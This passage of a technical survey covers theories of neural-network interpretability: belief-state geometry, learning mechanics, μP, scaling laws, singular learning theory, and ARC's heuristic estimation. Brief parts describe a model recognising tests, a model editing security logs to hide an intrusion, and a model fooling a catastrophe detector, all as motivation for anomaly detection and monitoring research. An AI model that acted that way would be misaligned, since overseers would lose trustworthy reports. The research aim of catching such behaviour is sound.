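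This second study drew on observation as well as theory. Piotrowski and colleagues say they saw the unexpected fractal first and then asked why it had that shape. They also noticed roughly how attention weakened with distance before deriving exact relations between the attention weights and the vectors that attention adds. Measurements confirmed most of those relations, though the first two positions did not fit exactly. The match to the fractal was close when each state printed its own symbol between 20% and 60% of the time, and got gradually worse outside that range. The researchers used the theory to work out what the attention had to approximate, and looking at the network helped them find the approximation.

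Transformers can get very close to the ideal observer. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), a network with 2.68 million weights matched the exact uncertainty of a hidden Markov model to within 0.000075 bits on average, on sequences no longer than those it was trained on.

The theory also predicts behaviour. A progress report from Simplex (2025), the research organisation behind much of this work, describes networks trained on tosses of 29 coins with evenly spaced biases. Each sequence comes from one coin, and the network must infer which. Before any tosses, the ideal prediction is heads with probability 0.5, which is exactly right if the coin is fair. After one head, it rises to about 0.66 because coins biased towards heads have become more likely. The expected error for a fair coin therefore rises from 1 bit to about 1.07 before it falls again. The trained networks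 also got worse at predicting the fair coin before they got better.

### Several processes at once

Text depends on many things, such as the topic, the speaker and the grammar of the sentence. If a network kept one probability for every combination, it would soon run out of room to store them. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues tested whether networks track such things separately in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026). They ran five independent processes and combined the outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432, so the data didn't label the five parts.

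Each process has a three-dimensional hidden state. A joint representation needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate ones need 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, whereas the joint representation would have needed 135. The main network had only 120 activations per position, too few for all 242 dimensions, but a larger one with 480 gave similar results. The five beliefs lay in nearly perpendicular planes.

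The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, so the ideal beliefs about the five processes become linked, and tracking them separately loses information. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With a lot of noise, they later used more dimensions and recovered some of the lost information, but with 20% random tokens they stayed close to tracking the processes separately.

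These results challenge one reason for using sparse autoencoders, the assumption that directions overlap only because the network has too few dimensions to keep them apart. Within each plane in this experiment, activations lie close together when they lead to similar predictions, and adding dimensions would not separate them.

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to two agents that respond to each other's outputs. Linear probes recovered the beliefs about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing the belief about one agent with another belief moved the network's predictions about 98% of the way to those the theory gives for the new belief. The same intervention was not effective for some other pairs of agents. The paper also proved that any pair of sequences can be described as the output of two interacting agents, so finding such a description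 for a language model's text would not be evidence that the text came from two agents.

### From artificial symbols to human text

All these networks learned from data whose rules the researchers had written. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead tested six open language models trained on ordinary data. They gave each model strings of 20,000 letters, in the form "F Q V F Q", generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they had designed themselves. The language models had to learn the rules from the prompt, and their predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters before levelling off.

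Probes then recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, this was higher than the R² achievable from the ideal next-letter probabilities alone. In the later layers, Balcells and colleagues replaced the activations for the last ten letters with ones for a different belief, and the models' predictions shifted to match that belief. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. But the scores overstate how well the models track beliefs. In most families, probes still did surprisingly well on strings in which each letter depended on at most the previous letter. The main model's predictions were typically only about as good as a rule that looks at the last three to five letters.

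This is good evidence that large models can form the predicted shapes, but a string of 20,000 random letters is very unlike human text. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found curved arrangements of beliefs in a language model on numerical tasks, but it also leaves open whether such shapes appear with natural language.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tried a compromise. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated features. The active feature changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring. Because Jerpelea controlled the steering, Jerpelea could calculate what an ideal reader should believe about the active feature at every token. A smaller transformer, trained from scratch on about 100 million tokens of this text, represented those beliefs with an R² of 0.49.

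Another transformer, trained on text in which the feature could jump to any of the other seven, scored 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the result therefore came from recognising the features, and the remaining 0.08 came from learning how they change.

The eight features also seemed to form a ring in the network, in the right order. Jerpelea suspected this was partly an illusion, because the activations might still carry traces of the previous feature, which was always a neighbour. The obvious ring disappeared when the analysis used only the text before the first change, but a weaker one remained. It accounted for 38% of the variation among the eight features, and the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. A circle like that of the months could therefore also form from how a hidden variable changes over time, rather than from how often words occur together.

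Only one of these studies searched for beliefs in a large model reading real text. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) grouped autoencoder features from Gemma-2-9B and looked for groups whose activity fitted a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. In five of the 13 candidate groups, position in the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature in the group did, either near the corners or in the interior. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. The test is lenient because position combines many features but is compared with only one at a time.

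The most promising group seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person. Steering towards a corner produced text of the intended kind 42% of the time, but one of the random groups reached 36%. Another group had the best predictions, but nobody could say clearly what it represented. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

### What would settle the question

The original prediction was unusually specific. Nobody would have guessed the fractal from strings of As, Bs and Cs, and the network could easily have lacked it. But the researchers could draw the fractal only because they knew the process that generated the strings. For human text, nobody has a list of the hidden states or the probabilities of moving between them.

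Shai and colleagues (2024) reply that any collection of token sequences can be treated as the output of a hidden Markov model, if the model can have infinitely many states and its probabilities can change over time. The theory therefore applies to text in principle, but researchers can't predict what shape to look for until someone specifies the states. Shai and colleagues also acknowledge that the full space of beliefs would not fit in a real network. Even for a board game, that space would need a corner for every possible position, so a network would have to compress it.

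Factoring is a plausible form of compression. Representing twenty hidden variables with three values each would take about 3.5 billion dimensions jointly but only 40 separately. In a footnote to the 2026 paper, Shai and colleagues argue that this puts the largest models under extreme pressure to factor. This is a good argument that large models represent variables separately, but it doesn't show which variables they represent.

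Levinson thinks the next step is to build datasets in which people can reliably label the hidden variable. One possibility is conversations among three people with the names removed. The researcher would know who was speaking, but the language model would have to infer it. A second model, given the speaker's identity, could estimate how likely each person was to write each word. From those estimates and how often the speaker changes, the researcher could approximate the ideal belief after each word and work out where it should lie in a triangle before examining the first model.

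The prediction would succeed only if the activations matched those beliefs better than an untrained network, the last few words or the model's own next-word probabilities did. Moving an activation to another point in the triangle would also have to change what the model predicts several words later. Balcells and colleagues could not establish that effect even for strings of letters. If a model inferred the speakers nearly as well as an ideal reader but failed these tests, the theory would be wrong about at least this kind of text.

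To read a model's belief that it is being tested, a safety team would also need labeled examples of tests and of real use, which would already be enough to train an ordinary probe. The theory would add a prediction of how that belief should change with each new piece of evidence, but only if the team could estimate how likely the evidence is in a test and in real use.

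## Theories of how training shapes a network

Anyone who trains a model knows the training procedure exactly, even though nobody knows the process that generates ordinary text. Two research programmes start from the training procedure. Learning mechanics takes its methods from physics, and singular learning theory draws on Bayesian statistics and geometry.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues chose the name "learning mechanics" because training resembles motion. Forces move an object through space, and gradients move a network through the space of its possible weights. They want a theory that starts from the equations of training and makes numerical predictions, mostly about averages over many weights and examples. They don't claim to have this theory yet. Their case that it is coming rests on five kinds of result:

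| Kind of result | Example in neural networks | Parallel in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified systems that people can solve exactly | Networks with no nonlinear steps | A weight on a spring |
| Limits in which some size becomes infinite | Infinitely wide layers | The ideal gas law |
| Simple laws found by measurement | Scaling laws | Kepler's and Boyle's laws |
| Rules for the settings of a system | Learning rates that suit any width | The Reynolds number, which predicts whether a fluid flows smoothly |
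| Behaviour that different systems share | Similar representations in different models | Magnets and fluids that behave alike near a critical point |

Limits help because very large systems can be simpler to describe than small ones. Describing a hundred gas molecules requires following every collision, but with 10²⁰ molecules the pressure obeys a short formula. When theorists let the width of a network go to infinity, they found two possible outcomes, depending on how they scaled its output. In the "lazy" outcome, each weight barely moves during training, but the tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. In the "rich" outcome, the neurons change what they respond to.

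The same contrast appears in small networks. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 neurons is trained to match the output of one with three. When the larger network's output was multiplied by 0.1, its neurons turned until they clustered around the directions of the smaller network's three. When the output was multiplied by 30, they hardly moved, although the error still fell. This matters for interpretability because a lazy network, like the second one, keeps roughly the random features it started with, so cataloguing them would reveal little about what it learned.

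The edge of stability is an example of a law that researchers measured before they could explain it. Suppose the error near its minimum is a parabola, ½Sw², where S is its sharpness and w is the distance from the minimum. One training step with learning rate η changes w to

w − ηSw = (1 − ηS)w

If the sharpness S is greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate, every step overshoots the minimum by more than the last one did. With η = 0.1, the limit is a sharpness of 20. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when they trained real networks using all the data for every step, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and levelled off, while the error kept falling over the long run. Theorists later showed that the oscillations caused by overshooting push the network towards flatter regions, which stops the sharpness from rising further. They still cannot explain quantitatively why it rises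 in the first place in realistic networks.

### Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

Training wastes computation if the learning rate is too low and becomes unstable if it is too high. Trying several rates on a large model is too expensive, so engineers tune the rate on a small model and reuse the result on the large one. In Imbue's *Learning mechanics*, an interview about the proposal, Jamie Simon compares this to testing a scale model of a bridge before building the real one. The scale model is informative only if the engineers know how stress and strain change with size.

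A neuron in a hidden layer multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results:

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here n is the width of the layer before it. The weights are random at first, so the terms have random signs and mostly cancel. Their sum grows only as √n, and engineers compensate by dividing the starting weights by √n. Training, however, changes all the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. With Adam, a common training method, each weight moves by roughly η at every step. If the inputs have a size of about 1, h therefore changes by about n × η:

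| Width | Learning rate | Change in h per step |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.001 | 0.256 |
| 4,096 | 0.001 | 4.1 |
| 4,096 | 0.0000625 | 0.256 |

The wide network needs a learning rate 16 times smaller because it is 16 times wider. The embedding layer's learning rate can stay the same, because that layer looks up a list of numbers for each token and does not add anything across the width. Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived such rules for every type of layer and called the result the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, because it lets the weights change as much as possible without the activations growing uncontrollably.

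In *Tuning Large Neural Networks via Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer*, Yang and colleagues (2021) tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the main training run.

The reason this works is not obvious, because the derivation makes assumptions that are false in practice. It assumes that the width goes to infinity while the number of training steps and the amount of data stay fixed, and that the changes in the weights line up perfectly with the inputs. In real training, the number of steps is large compared with the width, engineers usually add data as models grow, and the alignment is only partial. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026)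 looked for the reason by identifying four differences between μP and a standard scheme and training transformers with all 16 combinations.

Nearly all the benefit of μP came from its treatment of the embedding layer. The standard scheme in the comparison divides every layer's learning rate by the width, so the embeddings of a wide model learn too slowly and training becomes unstable. Correcting only this made the standard scheme transfer learning rates about as well as μP. The theory included the right change, but an ablation study was needed to identify which part of the theory's prescription mattered.

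Mathematicians have proved only part of what engineers rely on in practice. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) contains the first proof that the best learning rate settles at a constant value as width increases, but it covers only networks with no nonlinear steps. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) adds that the best rate might still settle too slowly to be useful at realistic widths. The method also has practical limits. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that it helps mainly early in training unless engineers also adjust the weight decay. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) describes an architecture in which learning rates did not transfer until researchers changed its scaling rules.

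People disagree about how much credit the theory deserves. Jamie Simon says in the interview that the method was a breakthrough and was used a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5. *Quick Paper Review*, a critical response to the proposal, accepts the method as the main exception to theory's poor practical record, but argues that engineers could have found the rules by experiment or with a simple toy model. It also reports that the engineers its author talked to had not found academic theories of this kind useful for language models.

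### Scaling laws and their unexplained exponents

Scaling laws have had a much larger influence on how companies build models, and nobody derived them from a theory. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that when data and computation are plentiful, a language model's error depends on its number of weights N roughly as

error = C / N^α

with α about 0.076. Ten times as many weights therefore multiply the error by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, and it takes about 9,000 times as many to halve it. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and computation. A company can measure the error of several small models, extend the line, and estimate how well a large one will predict text before paying to train it.

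The law doesn't explain why the error should follow a power of N, or why α has the value it does. One possible answer comes from Eric Michaud and colleagues, who proposed in 2023 that predicting text requires a great many separate skills. Suppose that text calls for the k-th most common skill with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), and that a model learns the n most common ones. Its remaining error comes from the skills it lacks:

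1/(n+1)^(1+α) + 1/(n+2)^(1+α) + … ≈ 1/(αn^α)

This power law has the right form if the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of weights. A smooth curve could then be the sum of many sudden improvements, one for each skill. But the explanation only derives the exponent for the error from the exponent for the frequency of skills, which is also unknown and would have to be measured independently.

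Other theorists have tried to derive the exponent from the geometry of the data or from superposition, and it may also depend on the architecture and the training method. Simon and colleagues see recent progress in work by Francesco Cagnetta and others that starts from the statistics of language, though the problem remains open. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic commentary, explains that the exact value matters little for its own sake, but predicting it would be a good test of a theory because it combines the effects of the data, the architecture and the training method in a single number. A theory that predicted it correctly would probably have the right concepts.

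### What the theory offers interpretability

Simon and colleagues do not expect learning mechanics to replace case studies. They call learning mechanics the physics of deep learning and interpretability its biology, and they add a psychology to study a model's abilities, personality and goals. They make this division because some questions are hard to answer with equations. Nobody can write a formula for telling cats from dogs in a photograph, so a mathematical theory is unlikely to explain what a "dog" feature means.

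It might, however, define what a feature is. It might also test four assumptions that, according to Simon and colleagues, interpretability researchers often make without stating them:

- Linear representability: features correspond to directions in the activations.
- Locality: a feature or circuit belongs to particular parts of the network.
- Sparsity: each feature or circuit matters for only a small fraction of inputs.
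- Compositionality: networks build complex computations out of simpler, separable ones.

A good theory would derive each assumption from the data and the training process, and show when that assumption fails. If theorists knew which kinds of data lead a network to use sparse directions, researchers would know when to trust a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. This is still a hope, because the definition of a feature is one of the paper's ten open problems.

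The theory could also explain how mechanisms form. Simon and colleagues hope it will do for interpretability what the theory of evolution did for biology. The derivations of the waves in modular addition and the circle of months are early examples.

Some sceptics say that people have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades and should have found it by now. Simon and colleagues answer that successful large networks are recent and have given theorists new phenomena to measure, and that more physicists and mathematicians now work on the problem. Other sceptics think language models are too complicated for a theory. Simon and colleagues reply that a theory of one small piece, such as learning rates, can be useful on its own.

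Others say that the field needs a theory of data instead, and the paper answers that it needs both. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* argued that the important complexity is probably in the data, because sophisticated theories of learning have been so hard to connect to the best language models. The reviewer was not persuaded that a theory of data would be any more useful, and added that toy models of superposition had arguably achieved more than all of deep learning theory, because at least one leading laboratory uses techniques that came from them.

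The last objection is that AI will understand itself before people understand it. Simon and colleagues expect the breakthroughs to come from people working with AI, and argue that human oversight will need a theory people can follow. Their forecast, made in April 2026, may prove wrong, but their argument about oversight doesn't depend on it.

They expect a theory to solve their ten open problems in the next decade. In the interview, Jamie Simon also gives "the next decade or so" for linking the separate results into something like a comprehensive theory. Even then, according to *Quick Paper Review*, there would be no hope of using the theory to work out the algorithms that a particular network has learned. This seriously limits its use to anyone who has to decide whether a particular model is safe, although the paper assigns that work to interpretability.

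### Singular learning theory

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models in which different settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, who founded the research organisation Timaeus, apply it to neural networks. Hoogland's *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025) compares AI to the steam engine, which people used before they had the science to prevent disasters. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues more specifically that most alignment techniques work by changing what a model trains on, so their effect depends on how data shape the model's internal structure and how that structure generalises.

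A tiny network that computes a × b × x and should always output 0 succeeds whenever a or b is 0, so its perfect solutions form two crossing lines. The point where they cross is a singularity. The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, an interview with Hoogland and Murfet, describes the loss landscapes of real networks as full of singularities, where a model can change internally without changing what it does.

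The learning coefficient, λ, measures how much room there is around a solution. The volume of weights whose error is within ε of the lowest possible shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε gets smaller. For a single weight w with error w², these weights lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is ½. If the error is w⁴, which is flatter near the minimum, λ is ¼. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the range 100-fold for w² but only tenfold for w⁴. In an ordinary statistical model with d weights, λ is d/2. In a neural network it is usually much lower, so λ serves as a measure of how complex a solution is.

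Watanabe's free-energy formula combines complexity with accuracy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples and L is the average error of the best solution in some region of weights. A Bayesian learner, which gives more weight to settings that explain the data better, comes to favour the region with the lowest F. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.010 and λ = 10, and a complex one has L = 0.005 and λ = 30:

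| Training examples | F of the simple solution | F of the complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 + 92 = 192 | 50 + 276 = 326 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 + 115 = 1,115 | 500 + 345 = 845 |

The learner uses the simple solution until it has seen about 43,000 examples and then switches to the accurate one. The theory therefore leads researchers to expect learning in stages, with sudden changes between them.

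Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a language model, but Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced a way to estimate it in 2023. They start from a saved copy of the network and let its weights wander, using training steps with added noise and a pull back towards the starting point. Then they measure how much the error rises:

estimated λ = (n / log n) × (average error while wandering − error at the start)

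With n = 100,000, a rise in error from 3.00 to 3.01 gives an estimate of about 87. In a flat region the error would rise less, so the estimate would be lower. The estimate also depends on the step size and the strength of the pull, so comparisons between copies of one network are more reliable than any single value.

In 2024 Hoogland, George Wang and others tracked this estimate while training a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million weights. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off, then used ordinary interpretability tests to find out what the model was learning in each:

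| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Which tokens often follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | Common longer sequences |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token, the first part of the induction circuit |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | The rest of the induction circuit |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | No major new structure that they identified |

The error fell throughout, and its curve alone would not have revealed most of the boundaries between stages. In the third stage the estimated λ also fell slightly, so the model was becoming both more accurate and simpler. The researchers used the theory to decide what to measure and when to look, but they still needed descriptive work to learn what had changed, and they already knew about induction heads.

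Later work measures how parts of a model respond to small changes in the training data. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), by Wang and others, used these responses to draw a map of tokens that grows more structured during training. The map showed the induction circuit forming, along with a previously undescribed structure for counting spaces. In 2026 Wang and Murfet reversed the procedure, working out which changes to the data would produce a chosen structure. They could speed up or delay the induction circuit in a small language model. They could also influence which algorithm a network learned in an artificial bracket-matching task where several algorithms fit the training data perfectly. Safety teams would like to use this method to make models honest, but nobody has shown that it works for anything so complicated.

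Tests of the theory on larger models have mainly used compression. In 2025, Timaeus researchers found that in the Pythia models, the estimated λ closely tracks how far a model can be compressed before it gets worse. This supports λ as a measure of complexity but does not show that free energy governs training.

That link is the weakest part of the programme, because engineers don't train networks by Bayesian inference. In *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*, Vaintrob says that for realistic models the argument that the theory is mathematically correct is "true but boring". A process may in principle take exponentially long to reach the state the mathematics describes. In practice it often gets there much sooner, but he warns against assuming this by default. The stages in the small language model are evidence that the theory's quantities are useful, whether or not its formula explains why each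 stage begins.

### Whether different models learn the same things

All this work would be much less useful if every network learned something different. Theorists would need a new theory for each model, and a catalogue of one model's features would stop being useful once that model was retired.

Networks with different random starts, training data and objectives often have similar representations, and sometimes even similar individual neurons, which is evidence for universality. Simon and colleagues also describe image generators with different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that models are converging on a shared representation of reality, an idea they called the Platonic representation hypothesis.

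Huh and colleagues compared models of images with models of text. They took about a thousand pictures with captions, gave the pictures to one model and the captions to the other, and found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model's activations. They then measured the average fraction of neighbours that the two models shared. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16. Chance would give about 0.01, so the two kinds of model have something in common, though most of their neighbours differ.

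Other measures give higher scores, but they can be misleading. One popular measure, centred kernel alignment, compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once. For two unrelated sets of random activations, with d numbers for each of m items, its usual form gives a score of about

d / (d + m)

With 1,000 items, the similarity score between unrelated networks is 0.09 at width 100 and 0.80 at width 4,000. Wider models would therefore seem to converge even if they had nothing in common.

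Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for such effects by shuffling the items, which destroys any real correspondence, and checking how high the scores remained. After the correction, most of the convergence in global measures disappeared. Agreement about which items are neighbours survived, even between images and text, but agreement about how far apart they are did not. Simon and colleagues cite this result as evidence that convergence depends crucially on the measure, and list the choice of measure as an open problem.

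In Imbue's interview, Jamie Simon says he expects models to be similar in some senses and not in others. He suspects that a useful measure of similarity will have to capture which functions a simple model, such as a linear probe, can easily learn from the representations. Such a measure would also suit safety work, where people want to know whether a probe for deception could be rebuilt on the next model.

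A catalogue of one model's features can't necessarily be reused for another model that places the same concepts near each other. Two models might both place Dallas near Houston but use different directions for Texas. The networks that learned to combine shuffles used similar methods but different representations, and most entries in the largest transcoder dictionaries changed when researchers retrained them on the same model. The kinds of feature in a catalogue may therefore carry over to a new model, but researchers will have to find and test the individual entries again.

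### Averages and rare failures

Learning mechanics mostly predicts averages, while many safety failures are rare. If a jailbreak works on one prompt in a million and raises the model's error by 10 on that prompt, the average error rises by only 0.00001, which is too small to notice on a scaling curve.

The commenter on *Interpretability through two lenses* who raised the example of a one-sentence rhyme was thinking of narrow corner cases, where they expect misalignment to appear more often than as one quantity drifting past a threshold. People also intervene locally, for example by steering a model while it writes, so a variable is useful to them only if it lets them control the model easily and predictably. Something like the entropy of all the activations would be too coarse to guarantee that the next word is harmless.

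The essay's author replied that the "second law of thermodynamics" for language models was only an illustration. A principle can be useful without being precise, like the law that rules out perpetual motion. The author also agreed that the messy details of features and circuits are worth studying. Simon and colleagues similarly leave high-level behaviour to other levels of study. Both largely concede the point about safety.

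The objection is weaker against theories that don't average over everything. The commenter noted that physics also studies sudden transitions, which are central to singular learning theory. The theory's newer methods measure how a model responds to a particular kind of text, so a researcher could study jailbreaks alone. But someone would first have to collect examples, and these wouldn't include jailbreaks that nobody has thought of.

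## Formal explanations that no person has to read

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, looked for a kind of theory that would help with the rare failures that theories of training mostly miss. It dropped the assumption, made in almost all other interpretability research, that a person must be able to understand an explanation of a network.

In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation is a text in a formal language that may be as long and as incomprehensible as the network itself. An algorithm uses this text to calculate, for example, how often the network will do something disastrous. The explanation is good if it makes the calculation accurate, whether or not anyone can follow it.

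### Assuming independence until there is a reason not to

Nobody can calculate exactly what a large network does on average, so the centre relies on heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by assuming its parts are independent unless someone has given a reason to think otherwise. The estimate changes with each new reason.

Take a neuron that computes z = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and outputs z if it is positive and 0 if not. Each input has mean 0 and variance 1. With no reason to connect the inputs, the variance of z is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If z roughly follows a bell curve, the neuron's average output is

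standard deviation of z / √(2π) = 0.40

Now suppose someone points out that both inputs depend on the same earlier neuron, which gives them a correlation of 0.5. We can update the estimate without running the neuron on any inputs. The correlation adds 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.48 to the variance, which raises the standard deviation to 1.22 and the estimate to 0.49.

The next layer needs to know how the outputs of this one vary together. If two such neurons have totals with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance c, their outputs have a covariance of

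c/4 + c²/(4π) + smaller terms

which is about 0.145 for c = 0.5. An algorithm can repeat these steps through the whole network. For more accuracy it can also track higher-order cumulants, numbers that measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve.

This is very different from testing. Suppose a heuristic argument gives an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, and then the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred random inputs. Anyone relying on samples would conclude that the average is close to 1. The centre's kind of estimator would raise its estimate only to 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, because it has been given no argument that the other inputs produce similar outputs. The centre calls such estimates mechanistic, though it has no formal definition of the word.

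Ignoring a hundred consistent results makes sense if a model can recognise tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano raised the same problem in a lecture in Toronto that November.

### Rare failures and unusual reasons

The centre mainly wants to use these explanations to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose a detector outputs 1 when a model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The detector's average output is then the probability of catastrophe. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling whole outputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the conditions separately would take only about three million in total. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate,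 even if nobody had ever seen it cause a catastrophe.

The estimate is reliable only if the reasons behind it are sound. If a single cause can trigger all three conditions, the true probability could be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher than the estimate. The detector also has to correctly identify what counts as catastrophic, and a model smarter than the detector might fool it.

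The second use is mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging an output that looks normal but arises for an unusual reason. For example, a model that checks server security might say "secure" in training because the logs show no intrusion. If it later says "secure" because it has edited the logs, the output is the same but the explanation from training no longer applies. In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center discussed this idea as a way to catch a model that turns against its users after behaving well. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by a researcher there, reports that nobody has stated the idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that work on it is mostly on hold.

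### Competing with random samples

In 2025 the centre adopted a benchmark for its estimates, which is to do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that this is always possible. For any type of network there should be a mechanistic estimator, and for any setting of the weights there should be an explanation not much longer than the weights themselves. Given the explanation and the time it takes to run about 1/ε² random inputs, the estimator should achieve

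squared error ≤ ε² × variance of the network's output

An explanation could simply state the answer without explaining it, so the full version of the principle requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network. A more practical version adds that a computer should be able to build the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training itself.

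Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) report the centre's main result in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They used cumulants to estimate the average outputs of networks 256 neurons wide, with random weights and inputs. With two hidden layers, their best methods beat ordinary sampling by a factor of about 1,000, and with four layers by a factor of 10 to 100. With eight layers, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. They also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the width, but the proof covers only polynomial activation functions.

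They also estimated the probability that an output exceeds a high threshold. The same amount of computation would allow 5,695 sampling runs, which would usually miss an event with a probability of two in a million. The new method estimated such probabilities with a typical error of under 30%.

These results are impressive, but the networks were untrained, so the estimator didn't need an explanation of anything they had learned. The experiments therefore test the part of the programme that assumes independence, not the part that finds and uses reasons against that assumption. The researchers also trained a small network to imitate a random one, using their estimates in place of samples. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, which they suspect is because their guarantees hold only for random weights.

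Depth is a problem even in untrained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) acknowledges that the centre's methods break down as networks get deeper, and invites outsiders to improve on them for at least $100,000 in prizes. The first main phase used networks with 32 layers, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. In *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, one entrant reports spending most of the effort on analysing the weights and concluding that this was "the wrong branch". A cleverer form of sampling did better, with 2.2 times less error than the contest's own sampling for the same computation. One entry doesn't show that sampling must do better on deep networks, but large language models such as GPT-3 are even deeper than the networks in that phase.

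### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

The centre has also studied trained networks. In *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk, Jacob Hilton described tests on transformers with one to four layers, where methods that used the model's internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling did. The centre then moved to simpler networks to work out the theory. By the end of 2025 it had made progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the last set of weights is trained, but had not fully solved that case.

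*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) is a collection of tiny trained networks published as test cases. One family takes a list of numbers and gives the position of the second largest. The largest network the centre believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. The centre also put substantial effort into a network with 432 weights, which has 16 hidden neurons and takes ten numbers, but failed to understand it fully. Hilton would consider even matching sampling on that network a major research breakthrough.

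His standard is much stricter than the one in most case studies. To explain why a network does well, a researcher has to estimate its accuracy from its structure. If there are ten possible answers, assuming that the network guesses gives a mechanistic estimate of 10%, but a very poor one. A full explanation must leave no more bits of surprise about the network's accuracy than the bits of selection that went into choosing its weights. Attribution graphs of Claude don't attempt anything like this. Hilton thinks that researchers in ambitious interpretability have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones.

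### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

Case studies have helped researchers produce proofs, which offer more certainty than heuristic estimates. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. The simplest proof is to run the network on every input, which requires no understanding of how it works. With four numbers that can each take 64 values, that means checking 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. A shorter proof has to use facts about the mechanism, for example that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output.

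Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of building such proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of it gave guarantees closer to the true accuracy. Researchers can use this to score an explanation without asking whether it looks convincing. Descriptive work can also contribute to formal guarantees in this way.

Small irregularities that no explanation covers make proofs difficult. A proof has to cover the case where they all push the output in the same wrong direction. With 100 leftover terms of size 0.01, that worst case is an error of 100 × 0.01 = 1. A heuristic argument can instead treat their signs as independent, in which case they should mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. As networks grow, the worst case grows much faster than the typical one, and a proof may guarantee nothing.

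This happened for about half the card-shuffling networks in the later study that reconciled the two accounts of them. Wilson Wu is the first author of that study and a lead author of the centre's paper on random networks. Heuristic estimates avoid adding up worst cases, but they lose the guarantee, and a safety team would worry about a model whose irregularities reinforce each other.

### Whether good explanations exist, and whether anyone can find them

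In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who has returned to lead the centre, sets out two bets behind its work. One is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. Nobody has proved this, but he argues that in mathematics and physics, people are often surprised by the result of a simulation and have eventually understood it in essentially every case. A sceptic could answer that mathematicians and physicists tend to choose problems they think they might be able to explain, whereas training selects networks only for performing well.

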